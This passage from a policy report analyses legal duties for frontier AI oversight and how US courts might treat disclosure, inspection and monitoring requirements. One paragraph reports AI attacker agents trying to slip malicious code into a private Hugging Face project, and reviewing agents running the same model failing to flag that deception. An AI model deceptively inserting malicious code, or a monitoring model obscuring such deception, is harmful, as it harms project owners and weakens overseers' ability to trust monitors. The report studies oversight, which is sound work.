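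There may not be enough evaluators to meet a legal duty. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. More money has not solved the shortage quickly, and a law that made every large developer hire evaluators at once would increase competition for them. Legislators could phase in the duty, starting with the developers whose models pose the greatest risks, while evaluators train more staff.

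Voluntary projects can prepare for a legal duty. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has run a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) presents the pilot as one way to give auditors secure access as the law begins to require it. AVERI also endorsed the Illinois bill, so at least one organisation that depends on voluntary access wanted a legal duty too.

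A statute would not make the evidence easier to read. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. These agents made errors that the investigators overlooked for some time. One summarised an attacker's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that their own agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A legal right to more transcripts would have made them depend on those agents even more.

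## Could US courts strike these duties down?

US courts could strike down some of these duties. They are most likely to strike down a law that makes a company publish judgements about its own model, and least likely to strike down one that makes it monitor the model. No court has yet ruled on a duty to publish interpretability findings, open a frontier model to inspectors or monitor its internals, so the best guides are cases about other industries.

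Companies can challenge these duties under three constitutional amendments. The First protects free speech, including the right not to speak. The Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches. All three bind the states as well as Congress, so companies could use them against SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

### When a state can make a company publish facts

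In *Zauderer* (1985), the leading case on forced disclosure, the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer's advertisement to disclose that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Philip Zauderer had told women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning those costs. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests, of which *Zauderer* is now the most lenient.

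| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states can rarely show |

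Narrowly defined, commercial speech is speech that proposes a sale. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also counts some disclosures that inform people about an actual or potential transaction. The bank's letter to a refused loan applicant would probably pass the *Zauderer* test, because it gives a customer facts about her own application.

The lenient test has become harder to use since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law on crisis pregnancy centres because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have since struck down scientifically controversial cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller.

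In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit halted parts of a California social media law. The law required platforms to report how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give statistics on the posts they flagged in each category, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The state defended the reports as factual transparency. The court held that they were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, as Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta* explains. It objected to California making platforms address politically charged topics in categories the state had chosen, but suggested that a state could require them to publish the moderation policies they already had.

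On 9 November 2026, the same court distinguished facts from judgements in a case about California's climate laws. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that a divided panel let the state require large companies to disclose their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, reasoning that these were facts about their operations that mattered to investors. The panel found that a second law, requiring reports on climate-related financial risk, was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to make subjective, forward-looking judgements on a politically contested issue. Both findings are preliminary.

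Who receives the disclosure also matters. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), drug makers challenged an Oregon law that made them report pricing information to the state. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, the ruling means that a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. The Oregon law's reporting duty survived intermediate scrutiny.

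### When disclosure takes a company's property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had to give the federal government test data to register its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark such data as secret and guaranteed protection, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978, companies had notice under the law that the government might disclose health and safety data, so they could not reasonably expect secrecy for data they submitted after that.

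Courts usually weigh the economic damage, the company's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The Supreme Court decided *Monsanto* mainly on the company's expectations. A developer that trained the coding agent before a disclosure law existed would therefore have a better claim than one that started afterwards.

Even a successful claim might not end the duty. Monsanto could not block the pesticide programme, because it could sue the government for compensation. But in 2002 a federal appeals court stopped Massachusetts from enforcing a law that could have exposed the ingredients of cigarettes. One judge in that case wrote that a state that destroys valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". A developer could use the same argument against a duty to publish its training recipe.

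The Oregon case also involved trade secrets, because the state could publish them if it decided that the public interest required it. A lower court called this a taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. Oregon had not published any, according to Inverse Condemnation. In the drug makers' petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation of secrecy. In June 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, 2026). It would be hard to call frontier developers highly regulated before 2026, so even a broad ruling against the drug makers might leave developers a claim over older models.

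### When an inspector needs permission

Los Angeles once let police inspect a hotel's guest register on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It held that a business must normally be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review such a demand before being penalized for refusing, unless there is consent or an emergency. Officials don't need evidence of a crime, because an administrative subpoena that the business can challenge is enough.

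The Court gives governments more freedom to inspect businesses in a few closely regulated industries, and in *Patel* it named only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. A state could argue that frontier AI is dangerous enough to be added, but the Court refused to add hotels and stressed that the category was narrow.

This objection has already come up in the debate over Anthropic's draft federal bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised its provisions on auditors' access to information but wrote that the access clause "has Fourth Amendment problems", in a comment quoted by thezvi. He did not elaborate. Based on *Patel*, one likely problem is that a clause punishing a developer for refusing an auditor's request, before a neutral party had reviewed that request, would resemble the hotel rule.

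A court could apply the Fourth Amendment to a private auditor if the law compelled access and sent the findings to the state, although a government could argue that the amendment restrains only the government and that developers often choose their auditors. In a 1989 case on drug tests for railway workers, the Supreme Court treated tests by private railways as searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them.

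Legislators could easily fix this defect by giving the developer a few days to challenge a demand before a judge and suspending penalties until the judge rules. This would matter most under a law like the FRONTIER Act, whose fines grow daily. Legislators could keep a faster procedure for emergencies.

### xAI's suit over training data

The closest pending case is *xAI v. Bonta*, which concerns training data rather than interpretability. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources and approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited disclosure the next day.

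In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made all but the search objection:

- **Property.** Its choice and mixture of data were trade secrets, and publishing them would destroy their value. It had begun investing in early 2023, before the bill existed, but the law reached back to models released since January 2022.
- **Speech.** The law forced it to publish particular content and was partly an attempt to influence what models say. Consumers cared how a model performed, so only rivals would use the details.
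- **Vagueness.** The law did not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a summary had to be. This is a due-process claim, separate from the three objections above.

California responds to the free-speech objection by arguing that facts which help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

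Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that, on the property claim, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. A developer that objected to an inspection would also have to describe a secret in enough detail to prove that it has one, which could reveal it. Courts can reduce that risk by letting the developer file the details under seal.

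The judge found that the law probably regulated commercial speech. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use the summaries. The language about bias that xAI relied on came from a supporter of the bill, not from its text. He leaned toward seeing the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim, which was not enough for an injunction. He also gave the vagueness claim little weight at that stage, since xAI had used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

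xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the drug-pricing and climate rulings, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

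The effect of xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013 on other AI transparency laws will depend more on the court's reasoning than on which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on speech could undermine the laws in California, New York and Illinois, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage elsewhere. A win for California might not protect those laws. The court could uphold AB 2013 because it requires developers to disclose facts about a product on sale, and much of a safety framework does not consist of such facts.

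### How four duties would fare

No court has ruled on the duties ranked below. The ranking is this report's analysis based on these tests, and a Supreme Court decision in the Oregon case could change it.

| Duty | Main objection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model | None of the three fits well | Lowest |
| Confidential access for a regulator | Search | Low, if a neutral official can review demands first |
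| Publishing a safety framework | Speech | Moderate for the company's practices, higher for its predictions about risk |
| Publishing interpretability findings | Speech and property | Highest if the company must explain how the model works |

Monitoring is the duty least likely to be struck down because it regulates what a company does. The developer of the coding agent would have to run probes or review logs, but it would not have to tell the public anything or give up a secret. Spending money to comply with a safety rule is not normally a taking. If the law also made the developer read its customers' work and pass it to the police, the customers might be able to claim an unconstitutional search.

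Confidential access avoids most of the speech problem because the Oregon ruling treats reports to the government less strictly than publication. The property claim is also weaker while the information stays secret. It would be stronger if an agency could publish what it received, or if an inspector leaked the weights after the government had promised to protect them. The search objection remains, but legislators can address it with procedural safeguards.

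A safety framework mixes facts with opinions. A developer that writes that staff review the agent's logs each month is describing its own operations, much like a company reporting its own emissions. SB 53 also lets the developer decide what to promise in its framework, so the state isn't dictating the content. But the framework must also describe how the company decides which capabilities could cause a catastrophe. A challenger would compare this with the climate-risk reports, and with a California law on children's safety online that the Ninth Circuit blocked because it required businesses to "opine on" the risk of harmful content. Political groups now spend heavily on elections to shape AI rules, which makes it harder to argue that the subject is uncontroversial. The state could reply that a dangerous product is a proper subject for commercial disclosure, but that reply is weaker for a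 model the developer uses in-house and doesn't sell.

The state could lower the risk of a court striking the duties down by requiring companies to publish their practices but send their predictions to a regulator confidentially. SB 53 already requires companies to submit assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models in this way.

A duty to publish interpretability findings would be the most open to challenge, because the science is disputed. Mahale found that competent analysts can reach contradictory explanations of the same model. A company forced to publish one could therefore argue that it is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, as food and weedkiller companies argued about cancer warnings. It could also argue that the findings reveal how it designed the model. A duty to report the methods and settings the company tried would be much easier to defend, because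 those are facts about its own work. While interpretability is immature, legislators therefore have a constitutional reason, as well as a practical one, to ask companies for a record of their interpretability work before asking for an explanation of the model.

### Federal action against state laws

The federal government has also threatened to challenge state AI laws in court. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to do so, listing interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules among the possible grounds. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, an instruction directly relevant to SB 53 and the laws modeled on it.

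The order does not itself override any state law, so the government still has to persuade a court. The interstate commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork from other states. It is also difficult to show that a state law conflicts with federal rules while Congress has not passed a frontier AI law.

xAI's own suit against Colorado's AI Act, which Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, dates to 9 April 2026, set no precedent on these duties, because the state replaced the act before any court ruled.

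A federal statute could settle the conflict between the federal government and the states, but it would not remove the constitutional objections. A developer could still argue that a federal duty to publish its findings is compelled speech, and federal inspections would need the same review procedure as state inspections.
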